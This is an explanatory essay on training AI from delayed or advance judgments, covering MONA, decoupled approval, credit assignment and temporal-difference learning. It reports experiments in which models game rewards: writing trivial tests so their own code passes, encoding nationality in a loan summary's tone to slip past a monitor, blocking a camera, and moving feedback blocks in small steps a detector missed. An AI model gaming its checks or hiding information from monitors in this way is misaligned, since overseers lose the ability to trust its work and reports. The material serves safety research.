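Initial reward can lead an AI to keep pushing people toward a life they hate, even though ignoring their later opinions might seem to remove any reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a counterexample adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial standard encourages him to become one. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps pushing him to continue because it still scores highly by his original standard.

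The natural-shifts objective leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. This objective is closely related to the counterfactual standard of Armstrong and colleagues, so the example also shows a limit of their remedy. An AI with an uninfluenceable standard can't gain by trying to change it, but may still change the person while pursuing something else.

These examples are small and invented, and they assume that developers know every standard a person might hold and how each action would change it. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem would be even harder without this knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

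ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious objective. The "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if every standard the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π under standard θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the AI must choose one that no other qualifying policy beats under some standard without doing worse under another.

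Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The AI is therefore allowed to encourage either career. It isn't allowed to show Bob the conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects, but it also isn't allowed to nudge Diana off the couch, because the original Diana objects.

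## Is it safer to approve actions in advance?

Approving an action in advance is safer in one respect, because if an AI receives its reward before the consequences appear, training gives it no reason to tamper with them. But the AI can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, the person or model that approves its actions. It is also unlikely to learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why the strategy is good.

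### Two ways to earn an undeserved score

Liang and colleagues see reliance on foresight as the weak point, because an evaluator can give a high rating to an assistant's false claim about a television before the television arrives. They therefore show the evaluator a simulated outcome.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) see hindsight as the weak point. Suppose an AI visits a pump twice. On the first visit, it can fit a working gauge or one stuck at "normal". The overseer doesn't know the second gauge is stuck but finds it an odd choice, and scores it 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the working gauge. On the second visit, the overseer scores the AI by the gauge's reading, and the score averages 0.6 with a working gauge and 1 with a stuck one.

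Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with later rewards as well as its own. Fitting the stuck gauge therefore gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and fitting the working gauge gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the AI learns to fit stuck gauges. Hindsight evaluation can have the same effect with a single score. If the overseer waits until the second visit to score the choice of gauge, the stuck gauge gets 1 and the working gauge gets 0.6.

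Both routes lead to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward for behaviour its designers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack single-step if one action is enough, as with the false claim about the television. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two actions, as when the AI fits the gauge and later benefits from its reading. They consider multi-step hacks more dangerous because early actions can undermine later evaluations or lead to situations no human has seen before. They would therefore keep later results out of the reward and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

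### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), makes the training short-sighted and relies on the overseer to look ahead. At step i, in state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over all later steps j.

MONA replaces the sum with a forecast:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

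Here r_I is the reward for the immediate result, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. To estimate this, the overseer can ask the AI for an explanation or commission months of research, but mustn't look at what the action led to. In the pump example, MONA compares only the first-visit scores, 0.6 and 0.5, so it favours the working gauge even if the overseer never discovers that the other gauge is stuck.

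Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA narrows what the AI has an incentive to control, meaning anything through which its action can affect its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the AI an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The AI may therefore still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action.

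If the overseer scored both gauges 0.6, training with MONA would favour neither, and the AI might fit the stuck one out of habit. Lindner, a co-author of the paper, accepts this in the interview with Filan but expects the first steps of a hack will usually look strange enough to lose some approval.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but wasn't instructed to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, Gemini was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged.

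The model trained with MONA received the same kinds of score, but training didn't reward its tests for the later success of its code. The model earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. It could still hack the reward in a single step by writing code that listed each test input with its expected answer. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say this sometimes happened, although a penalty for long code kept it from increasing the reward. The setting was also somewhat artificial, since the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

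In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only that summary to accept or reject the applicant. It was supposed to ignore nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to this, and ordinary training exceeded it.

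A monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none under either method, but ordinary training had taught the model to convey nationality through tone. One applicant, for example, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described these finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh, which meant "accept", but emphasised how little money was left when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality to English. In one run they accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone, so the penalty probably didn't cause the concealment.

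The third experiment used a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn another reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

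MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had started out always using it. When Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent to plan several steps ahead, it performed better when approval was inaccurate but eventually learned to block the camera. The safe number of steps depended on how complicated the hack was, which developers wouldn't normally know.

These results don't show that foresight is safer in general. The overseers' ratings were imperfect, but these experiments gave the AI little opportunity to talk the overseers into a bad decision. The shopping experiments had the opposite limitation, because each ended with a single purchase and so left the assistant no later evidence to tamper with.

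### When results leak into approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The AI couldn't coordinate with its later decisions because it no longer made them. But it learned to choose a tone that led the frozen copy to the profitable decision, so nationality affected the result again.

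They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how useful the action would be if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it would be if the AI finished the task | Rejects plans the overseer can't follow |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well |
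| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The AI can nudge the overseer towards completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The AI can exploit anything the simulator includes |
| Waits for the real result | The same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Scoring a pump repair after five years belongs in the last row. Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight is closest to the fourth row, with the customer as the overseer, because the customer makes the purchase and a simulator supplies the result. The assistant can't change the simulated product, but it can steer the customer towards a purchase that will look satisfactory afterwards, such as the $950 dishwasher.

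### Asking about an action the AI didn't take

Approval can also go wrong if an action interferes with its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating the action the AI takes from the action the overseer scores. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the overseer to score the other, and training uses that score to adjust only the probability of the scored action.

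Suppose the AI can repair a pump, which the overseer rates 0.7, or reset the scoring terminal, which the overseer rates 0.2. Resetting the terminal adds 1 to whatever score the overseer enters next. If the AI is scored on the action it takes, resetting earns 1.2 and repairing earns 0.7.

If the two draws are independent and the AI resets the terminal half the time, questions about the two actions are equally likely to come after a reset. Both scores therefore rise by 0.5 on average, to 1.2 for repairing and 0.7 for resetting, which preserves the overseer's ranking.

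The general argument takes one line. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the action k in the question, c the amount added by tampering, and ∇log π(k) the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[ (δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) · ∇log π(k) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇log π(k) ].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so making one more likely makes others less likely. This leaves only the part with the true approval.

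Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback, so agents could change it by pushing the blocks. The table gives results for two standard learning algorithms. Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates how good each action is and usually picks the best.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
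|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval of single actions, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small stages that the detector missed. Each result averages only two training runs. The overseer giving approval was a program that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, so it was far better informed than most people would be.

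The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally, which isn't always true. Suppose that, instead of resetting the terminal, the AI can give the pump's owner a sales talk. The owner would normally rate the talk 0.2, but hearing it raises that rating by 1 and leaves the rating of repairs at 0.7. If the AI gives the talk with probability p, the owner, when asked about the talk, rates it 0.2 + p on average. Training then discourages the talk if p is below one half and encourages it if p is above. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work when the AI is unlikely enough to choose such actions. Decoupling reduced tampering in their 3D world, even though that world doesn't satisfy the assumption.

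Decoupling is hard to combine with hindsight because nobody observes the consequences of an action the AI didn't take. If the AI replaced the seal and the evaluator is asked about replacing the bearing, they can wait five years and still not know how a new bearing would have done. They could predict the result, but then they would be relying on foresight again. They could look at another pump where the AI did replace the bearing, but the AI may have influenced the evidence from that pump, and that influence would affect the score.

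### Can approval match training on outcomes?

An overseer can't give proper credit for an idea they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty learning "Move 37", for example, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be brilliant.

Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and other surprising moves by Go programs make sense if a person looks about ten moves ahead. Filan suggests training a player on approval from a program as good as a strong amateur, to see how far the player can surpass it. Lindner expects approval to produce better work than imitation because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent when he wouldn't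 have thought of it himself.

The theory partly supports approving actions in advance. If the overseer correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, an AI that picks the best action at every step does at least as well as the expert. If the predictions describe the best possible continuation instead, the AI's policy is optimal. But both results assume accurate predictions, which an overseer lacks when an idea is new.

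In the comments on the blog post, one reader asks about an AI that operates a computer. If judges score every action without seeing its results, wouldn't training produce actions that impress them but accomplish nothing? A reply gives the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The AI would waste some clicks but still be useful. The reply leaves open whether it would be as useful as an AI trained on outcomes.

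Another commenter argues that it is easier to fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about one step. They would have raters mark down any step the raters can't follow, even if it is correct. This would make the AI easier to supervise but would sacrifice some of its best ideas. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

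### Training the overseer on hindsight

Developers could use some hindsight without waiting for the final outcome. The reply about the restaurant recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. For a pump, this might be the result of a pressure test just after the repair. The AI could still interfere with the test, but it would have much less time to do so than it would over five years of service.

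They could also use old outcomes to improve the overseer's forecasts and reward the AI only with those forecasts. For example, five-year records from earlier pumps would correct the evaluator who believes that 70% of patches are sound when the true figure is 45%. A new replacement would then score 0.6 and a new patch 0.45 on the day of the repair. Later events can't change the reward for that repair, so the AI gains nothing by tampering with them.

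However, the forecaster may learn to predict undeserved scores. Suppose the old scores came from the evaluator who didn't know about the paint, and averaged 0.818 for painted pumps and 0.6 for the rest. A forecaster trained on these scores gives painted pumps 0.818 without waiting for the inspection, so an AI that considers only one action at a time now has a reason to paint.

Filan and Lindner discuss a general form of this problem, in which an overseer foresees that a plan will score well but doesn't see the trick behind the score. An overseer who didn't foresee the high score would have no reason to approve the plan, and one who also saw the trick would reject it. Lindner thinks the problem is unlikely to arise for a person who imagines how a plan would unfold, but accepts that it could happen with a prediction market. It seems at least as likely with a forecaster trained on hindsight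 scores, because it can learn which actions score well without learning why.

Private information causes another difficulty. Suppose the AI at first truthfully reports whether its vibration reading points to the seal or the bearing. In the records, replacing the reported part always works, so the forecaster learns to score such repairs 1. If seals are easier to replace, the AI can then save effort by always reporting a bad seal, although 30% of the pumps have a bad bearing. Direct hindsight would penalise each failed repair, but the forecaster lowers its score for all such repairs to 0.7 only once enough failures reach the records.

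Developers can reduce both problems by giving the overseer direct access to the sensor and by training the forecaster on evidence the AI couldn't influence. This evidence might come from pumps that humans repaired or that independent engineers have taken apart. But it may not help the forecaster much with a repair method that only the AI uses.

In an early test of learned overseers on the camera task, Heath trained one model to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at the task also has few chances to hack it. Heath's models could also learn from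 examples of hacking, whereas an overseer with only hindsight scores may have no record of which successes were hacks.

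## How can one action be credited from a late judgment?

Developers can credit one action from a late judgment only if they separate its effect from the other causes of the outcome. They can compare many runs, predict the outcome before and after each action, or repeat a run with one action changed. They can also ask an evaluator to divide the credit, but the AI's own account of its work may influence the evaluator's answer.

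### A hundred actions and one score

Suppose an AI takes 100 actions while running a plant for a year, and an evaluator then gives the whole year one score. The score is the sum of the actions' effects, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. For one action, the AI can choose between two options, one of which is better by 0.5 on average.

The variances of independent effects add, so the score has a variance of 100. If the AI tries each option in n runs, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2 × 100/n). A difference of 0.5 equals two standard errors when n is 200/0.25², or 3,200. If the evaluator could score that action alone, the variance would be 1 instead of 100, and 32 runs per option would be enough.

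The evaluator in this example makes no mistakes, but its total contains very little information about any one action. If developers vary all 100 choices independently, the same 6,400 runs can test every choice at once. With a separate score for each choice, 64 runs would be enough.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews 69 papers on this problem in language models. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, typically takes between 10 and more than 100 turns, and runs in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64. If training gives the whole run a single score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that each action's signal-to-noise ratio is roughly 100 times worse in a run of 100 turns than in a run of one.

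### Influences outside the AI's control

Factors other than the AI's actions can also add noise to the score. If the plant's water quality adds variation with a standard deviation of 10, the variance doubles to 200 and the test needs 6,400 runs per option.

Developers can remove much of this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of how well the run would have gone on average. The baseline doesn't distort training as long as it doesn't depend on the action, for the same reason that adding a constant to every score did no harm in decoupled approval. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, has the model attempt each task several times and uses the average score as the baseline, so the model isn't penalised for drawing a hard task. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and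 each failure as −0.25.

But every action in an attempt still gets the same number, so this baseline leaves the noise from the other 99 actions untouched.

Outside influences can also bias the comparison. If the AI uses patches mainly at plants with dirty water, patches will look worse than they are, however many runs the developers collect. To avoid this bias, the developers would have to compare patches and replacements at the same plant, or assign them at random.

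### When the policy changes before the score arrives

Delay hurts a learner's performance even if each score concerns only one action. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives each result later. They measured performance by regret, the reward that the best single option would have earned minus the reward the learner earned.

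In their stochastic setting, each option's results always follow the same probabilities, so an old result is as informative as a new one. Delay then adds at most

Σ Δ_i · E[G_i]

to the expected regret, where Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best one, and G_i is the largest number of results for option i that are outstanding at any time. Suppose an AI repairs one pump a day and learns the result five years later, so at most 1,825 results are outstanding. Replacements are sound 60% of the time and patches 45%. The delay therefore costs at most about 0.15 × 1,825 = 274 sound repairs, whether the AI works for ten years or a hundred.

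In the adversarial setting, results can change in any way from one decision to the next, so a five-year-old result may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues' method runs many copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its last result before making another decision. With 1,825 results outstanding, 1,826 copies share the decisions, and each learns from only a small part of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, as it often does, the guaranteed upper limit on regret becomes √1,826, or about 43, times as large.

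A later paper, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), gives the best achievable rate in the adversarial setting as √(TK) + √D, where T is the number of decisions, K the number of options and D the sum of all the delays. Delay now adds to regret instead of multiplying it, but the added regret keeps growing as the learner makes more decisions, unlike in the stochastic setting.

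Training an AI on late scores probably falls somewhere between the two settings. A good seal lasts about as long as it did five years ago, so old results are still some evidence about seals. But the value of an action also depends on what the AI does next. A cheap seal may be a sensible choice for an AI that checks the pump every month and a bad one for an AI that never comes back. By the time the five-year score arrives, the developers have retrained the AI many times, so the score reflects how the seal worked out under a policy that nobody uses any more.

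### Results that have not happened yet

Developers who don't want to wait five years must decide how to treat the pumps whose results aren't known yet. Online advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy up to a month after seeing an advertisement. An advertiser who counts every click that hasn't yet led to a sale as a failure will underestimate how often clicks lead to sales, and will favour advertisements whose sales come quickly.

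For example, suppose 10% of clicks on one advertisement and 12% of clicks on another eventually lead to a sale. After a week, 90% of the first advertisement's sales have happened but only half of the second's. The first appears to have a success rate of 9% and the second 6%, so the advertiser picks the worse one.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed a model for such delays. As *Display advertising* (2017) explains, it treats the final result of a click without a sale as unknown, and estimates the chance of a sale together with the time that sales take. If p is the chance of an eventual sale and F is the share of eventual sales that have happened by now, a click without a sale so far still has a probability of

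p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

of leading to one. After a week, this is 0.06/0.94, or 6.4%, for the second advertisement and 1.1% for the first.

With pumps, the mistake is reversed because the late event is a failure. A developer who counts every pump still working at six months as a success will favour repairs that fail slowly. The correction depends on knowing how long failures take, which developers usually learn from older cases. It can go wrong if the AI starts using a new kind of seal that lasts two years and then fails. The correction also can't distinguish a late result from one that will never arrive.

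### Predicting the outcome before and after each action

Return decomposition divides one late score among the actions that led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network to predict the final score from an incomplete record of a run. If M_k is the prediction after step k, the credit for that step is

c_k = M_k − M_{k−1}.

When the last prediction equals the final score, the credits add up to that score minus the first prediction. If the predictions are calibrated, they also form a martingale, so the credits are uncorrelated. In the 100-action example, a perfect predictor would split the variance of 100 into 100 pieces of 1. Each action's credit would then contain only that action's effect, and 32 runs per option would be enough.

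*RUDDER* reported much faster learning in small simulated tasks. In one task, increasing the delay from 10 steps to 50 raised the number of training episodes the method needed from about 3,500 to 3,900. A Monte Carlo method, which learns directly from complete returns, went from 10,900 to 73,200. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later versions that instead look for step-by-step rewards that add up to a run's score.

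The predictor has to learn from the same late scores, so the method works best when similar actions occur in many runs. The record must also show what each action did. If the AI seats a seal badly and the record doesn't show it, the prediction won't fall until the pump leaks seven months later. The method then assigns the blame to whatever the AI did that day, even if that was an oil change done correctly.

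*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that search through documents for a short answer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates the probability of the correct answer, given what the agent has found so far. The agent earns credit for narrowing the gap between this estimate and certainty, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, and a useless search earns nothing. An agent can therefore get credit for finding the right document even if it later gives the wrong answer.

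On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, this raised accuracy from 30.0% with GRPO to 35.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 36.4% to 42.6% for one with 30 billion.

Tao and colleagues also had to account for delayed effects. A search usually returns only a list of links, and the correct answer becomes more probable when the agent opens one of them. They therefore gave each call partial credit for the progress made over the next few calls. With the smaller model, a moderate window gave the 35.6%, but the longest window they tried gave only 28.9%, possibly because it credited calls for progress they had little to do with. They did only one training run per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The method also needs a short answer that the developers already know, which they don't have for a pump repair or career advice.

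### How likely was the action, given the outcome?

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work backwards. Suppose an AI that can't tell which part of a pump is faulty replaces the seal half the time and the bearing half the time. Out of 1,000 repairs, 350 of the 500 seal replacements fix the pump, and 150 of the 500 bearing replacements do. Seal replacements make up 50% of all repairs but 70% of the successful ones, so replacing the seal gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when a repair succeeds, and replacing the bearing gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The colour of the pump's paint is distributed the same way among all repairs and among successful ones, so it gets a weight of 1, which means it made no difference.

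By Bayes' rule, the same weight is a ratio of success rates:

P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state).

Repairs with new seals succeed 70% of the time and repairs in general 50%, so the ratio is again 1.4. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses this form for language-model agents, because estimating the chance of success before and after an action is easier than estimating probabilities for everything the agent might have written.

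Either form requires estimating the probabilities. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model for this. The method adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. It combines the result with the ordinary whole-run score, which is cruder but more stable.

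With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The calculation took about 8% of the training time. But GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different runs, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%. The gains over GiGPO are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the results are better evidence for crediting individual steps than for this particular method.

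Tan and colleagues also take a shortcut that can misplace credit. They divide by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run instead of the action's ordinary probability, which is hard to calculate. An action that the model would almost certainly have taken anyway can then get extra credit, although its true weight is close to 1.

Crediting single steps also introduces noise. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adjusts the mix of whole-run and single-step credit for each decision, based on how improbable the response was under the model. It reports that this method had the highest average success rates of those it compared on the same two tests.

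### Repeating the run with a different action

The most direct method is to go back to the moment before an action, try something else, and compare the outcomes. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both runs start from exactly the same state, follow the same policy afterward, and are scored the same way. The estimate applies only to that alternative and that policy. Restoring the state can be difficult even in software, because rerunning a model on the same text may not restore its internal state or the websites it was using. Some physical actions, such as repairing a pump, can't be reversed exactly, so developers would have to assign repairs at random among similar pumps.

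Zhang also shows why a written record may not be enough. To apply this to the pumps, suppose half have one fault and half have another. The AI detects the fault with a sensor, always chooses a new seal for the first and a new bearing for the second, and never records the reading. Every repair works. It could be that a new seal would have fixed all the pumps and a new bearing only half of them, or the reverse. The records would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could determine which part is better on average.

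Credit is also harder to define when actions depend on each other. Suppose a repair has a value of 1 but works only if the AI both replaces the seal and tightens the bolts. If each step's credit is the value lost by leaving it out, each gets 1, and the credits add up to 2, twice the value of the repair. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each step contributes across every possible order of the steps, and gives each 0.5. For 100 actions, an exact calculation would involve 2^100 combinations, so programs estimate the Shapley value from a sample.

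For training, however, the direct comparison is enough, even if the credits don't add up. It measures whether changing one action would help while the rest of the policy stays the same.

### When the AI explains its own success

An AI can also help assign credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), search agents summarized their work and named the turns that had produced important evidence. In successful runs, training gave those turns extra credit. Yin and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit this by naming every turn, so they also compared each named turn with similar turns in other attempts at the same question.

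A turn got the largest bonus if it was named in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones. It got no bonus if it was named in both successful and failed attempts. In a failed attempt, a turn got a larger penalty if it was named in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

| How training assigned credit | 8B model | 32B model |
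|---|---|---|
| Equally to every turn, with ordinary summaries | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Extra for turns the agent named, unchecked | 28.9% | 41.0% |
| Adjusted for randomly chosen turns, checked against other attempts | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Adjusted for turns the agent named, checked against other attempts | 40.6% | 47.0% |

For the smaller model, relying on the agent's own account was no better than giving every turn equal credit. Checking the account against other attempts made it useful. Checking added 6 points for the larger model, but that is only about five of the test's 83 questions. The 12-point gain for the smaller model is harder to attribute to chance.

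This check requires many attempts at the same question and an answer that a program can mark. Without these, developers might ask an evaluator to divide the credit after reading the record, much of which the AI may have written. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway language-model judges even when its actions stay the same. *C2-Faith* (2026) notes it is unclear whether such judges can reliably tell reasoning that supports an answer from reasoning that only sounds plausible.

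An evaluator who knows how things turned out can still be misled about why. Suppose every run is worth 1, entirely because of a careful repair. In some runs the AI also writes planning notes, which achieve nothing, and a report claiming that the notes helped. If the evaluator scores whole runs, runs with and without notes both average 1, so training does not favour notes. But if the evaluator scores each action separately and believes the report, it may give 0.5 to the notes and 0.5 to the repair. Training then rewards note-writing and under-rewards the careful repair, even though the total is still correct.

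Developers could hide the report from the evaluator, but the evaluator may need it to understand a complicated run. They could also prevent the AI from writing notes in a random half of runs and compare total scores between the two halves. Zhang treats a judge's credit as only a stand-in for an action's real effect until someone has checked it in a similar way. Finding an effect of 0.5 among 100 actions takes about 3,200 runs per option, so developers could test only a sample of actions and use the results to correct the evaluator's credit for similar ones.

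## Can earlier judgments stand in for later ones?

An earlier judgment can stand in for a later one if the evaluator is calibrated and the early evidence captures every way the action affects the outcome. Developers can then learn which actions work years sooner and from fewer cases. If the early evidence leaves something out, training can favour actions that look better at six months but turn out worse at five years. An AI that can sway the six-month judgment can also win approval regardless of the later outcome.

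### Learning from the next judgment

Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains each judgment towards the next one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains it with a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday 75%. The conventional method waits until Saturday and corrects all the week's forecasts. TD learning raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

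Let P_t be the score that the evaluator's current rule gives at time t. The update is

P_t ← P_t + α · (P_{t+1} − P_t),

where α sets how far the score moves, and the outcome U takes the place of the last P. If α is 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday goes from 0.5 to 0.525. Training an estimate towards a later estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

Learning from a later forecast can work better than learning from the final outcome, as Sutton shows with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. The player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position as a win. TD learning would give it the bad position's 10% chance of winning, which is probably closer to the truth. The win depended on luck after the bad position, and the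 10% estimate already averages over that luck.

TD learning can also mix later scores with the outcome. If the outcome arrives n steps after time t, the target for P_t is

(1 − λ) · (P_{t+1} + λ·P_{t+2} + … + λ^(n−2)·P_{t+n−1}) + λ^(n−1)·U,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the target is the next score, and with λ = 1 it is the outcome. For example, suppose a pump gets a "good" report at six months but turns out to be unsound. The target for its day-of-repair score is 0.818 if λ is 0, 0 if λ is 1, and 0.409 if λ is 0.5.

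Sutton compared values of λ on a simple random walk. A walker starts on the middle of five squares and steps left or right at random until it leaves at one end, and the program estimates the chance of leaving on the right from each square. Across 100 training sets of ten walks each, learning only from outcomes gave the worst estimates. λ = 0 worked best when the program trained on the same walks repeatedly, but a value of about 0.3 worked best when it trained on them only once. With λ = 0, an outcome changes only the last judgment before it, so it takes many passes to affect the first.

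### Errors that average zero

For a calibrated evaluator, the difference between one score and the next averages zero. The pumps' rises of 0.218 and falls of 0.424 therefore cancel out on average, and training leaves the day-of-repair score at 0.6. If that score had started at 0.7 and the six-month scores were correct, the average difference would be −0.1, and training would lower the score to 0.6.

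In *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, Jia and Zhou (2021) prove a converse for systems that change continuously and randomly. If the scores form a martingale from every starting point, and the last score always equals the outcome, every score is the correct expected value. The second condition rules out the evaluator who gives every pump 0.9. When value arrives gradually, as with a pump that saves money each month, the martingale is the value received so far plus the estimate of what is still to come.

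Correct scores have to move when evidence arrives, so training an evaluator to make the changes between its scores as small as possible can make its scores less accurate. For the pumps, the squared changes in the correct scores add up to 0.24 on average. An evaluator could reduce this to 0.19 by giving pumps with "good" reports 0.709 and those with "bad" reports 0.388, but these scores are wrong, since they lie halfway between the correct scores and 0.6.

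Jia and Zhou show the same mistake in a task where a program predicts the final value of a random path. The path is equally likely to go up or down, so the best prediction is always its current value. But when the program was trained to minimise the squared changes in its predictions, it learned to predict only a quarter of the current value at the halfway point. TD learning avoids this by adjusting the earlier score while treating the later one as fixed. The method is designed to find scores whose errors average zero whatever the earlier evidence, and calibration tests check for the same condition.

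### How many cases it saves

Suppose developers want to estimate the average value of a repair method with a standard error of 0.05. Final outcomes have a variance of 0.24, so the developers would need to follow 0.24/0.05², or 96, pumps for five years. The six-month scores have a variance of 0.092, so following 37 pumps for six months would be enough.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain where such savings come from. In their main example, a company tests 100 designs for a web page. A few visitors click through to a checkout page, and a few of those buy something. The company could count the sales from each design, or it could multiply each design's click rate by the share of checkout visitors who buy, calculated across all 100 designs.

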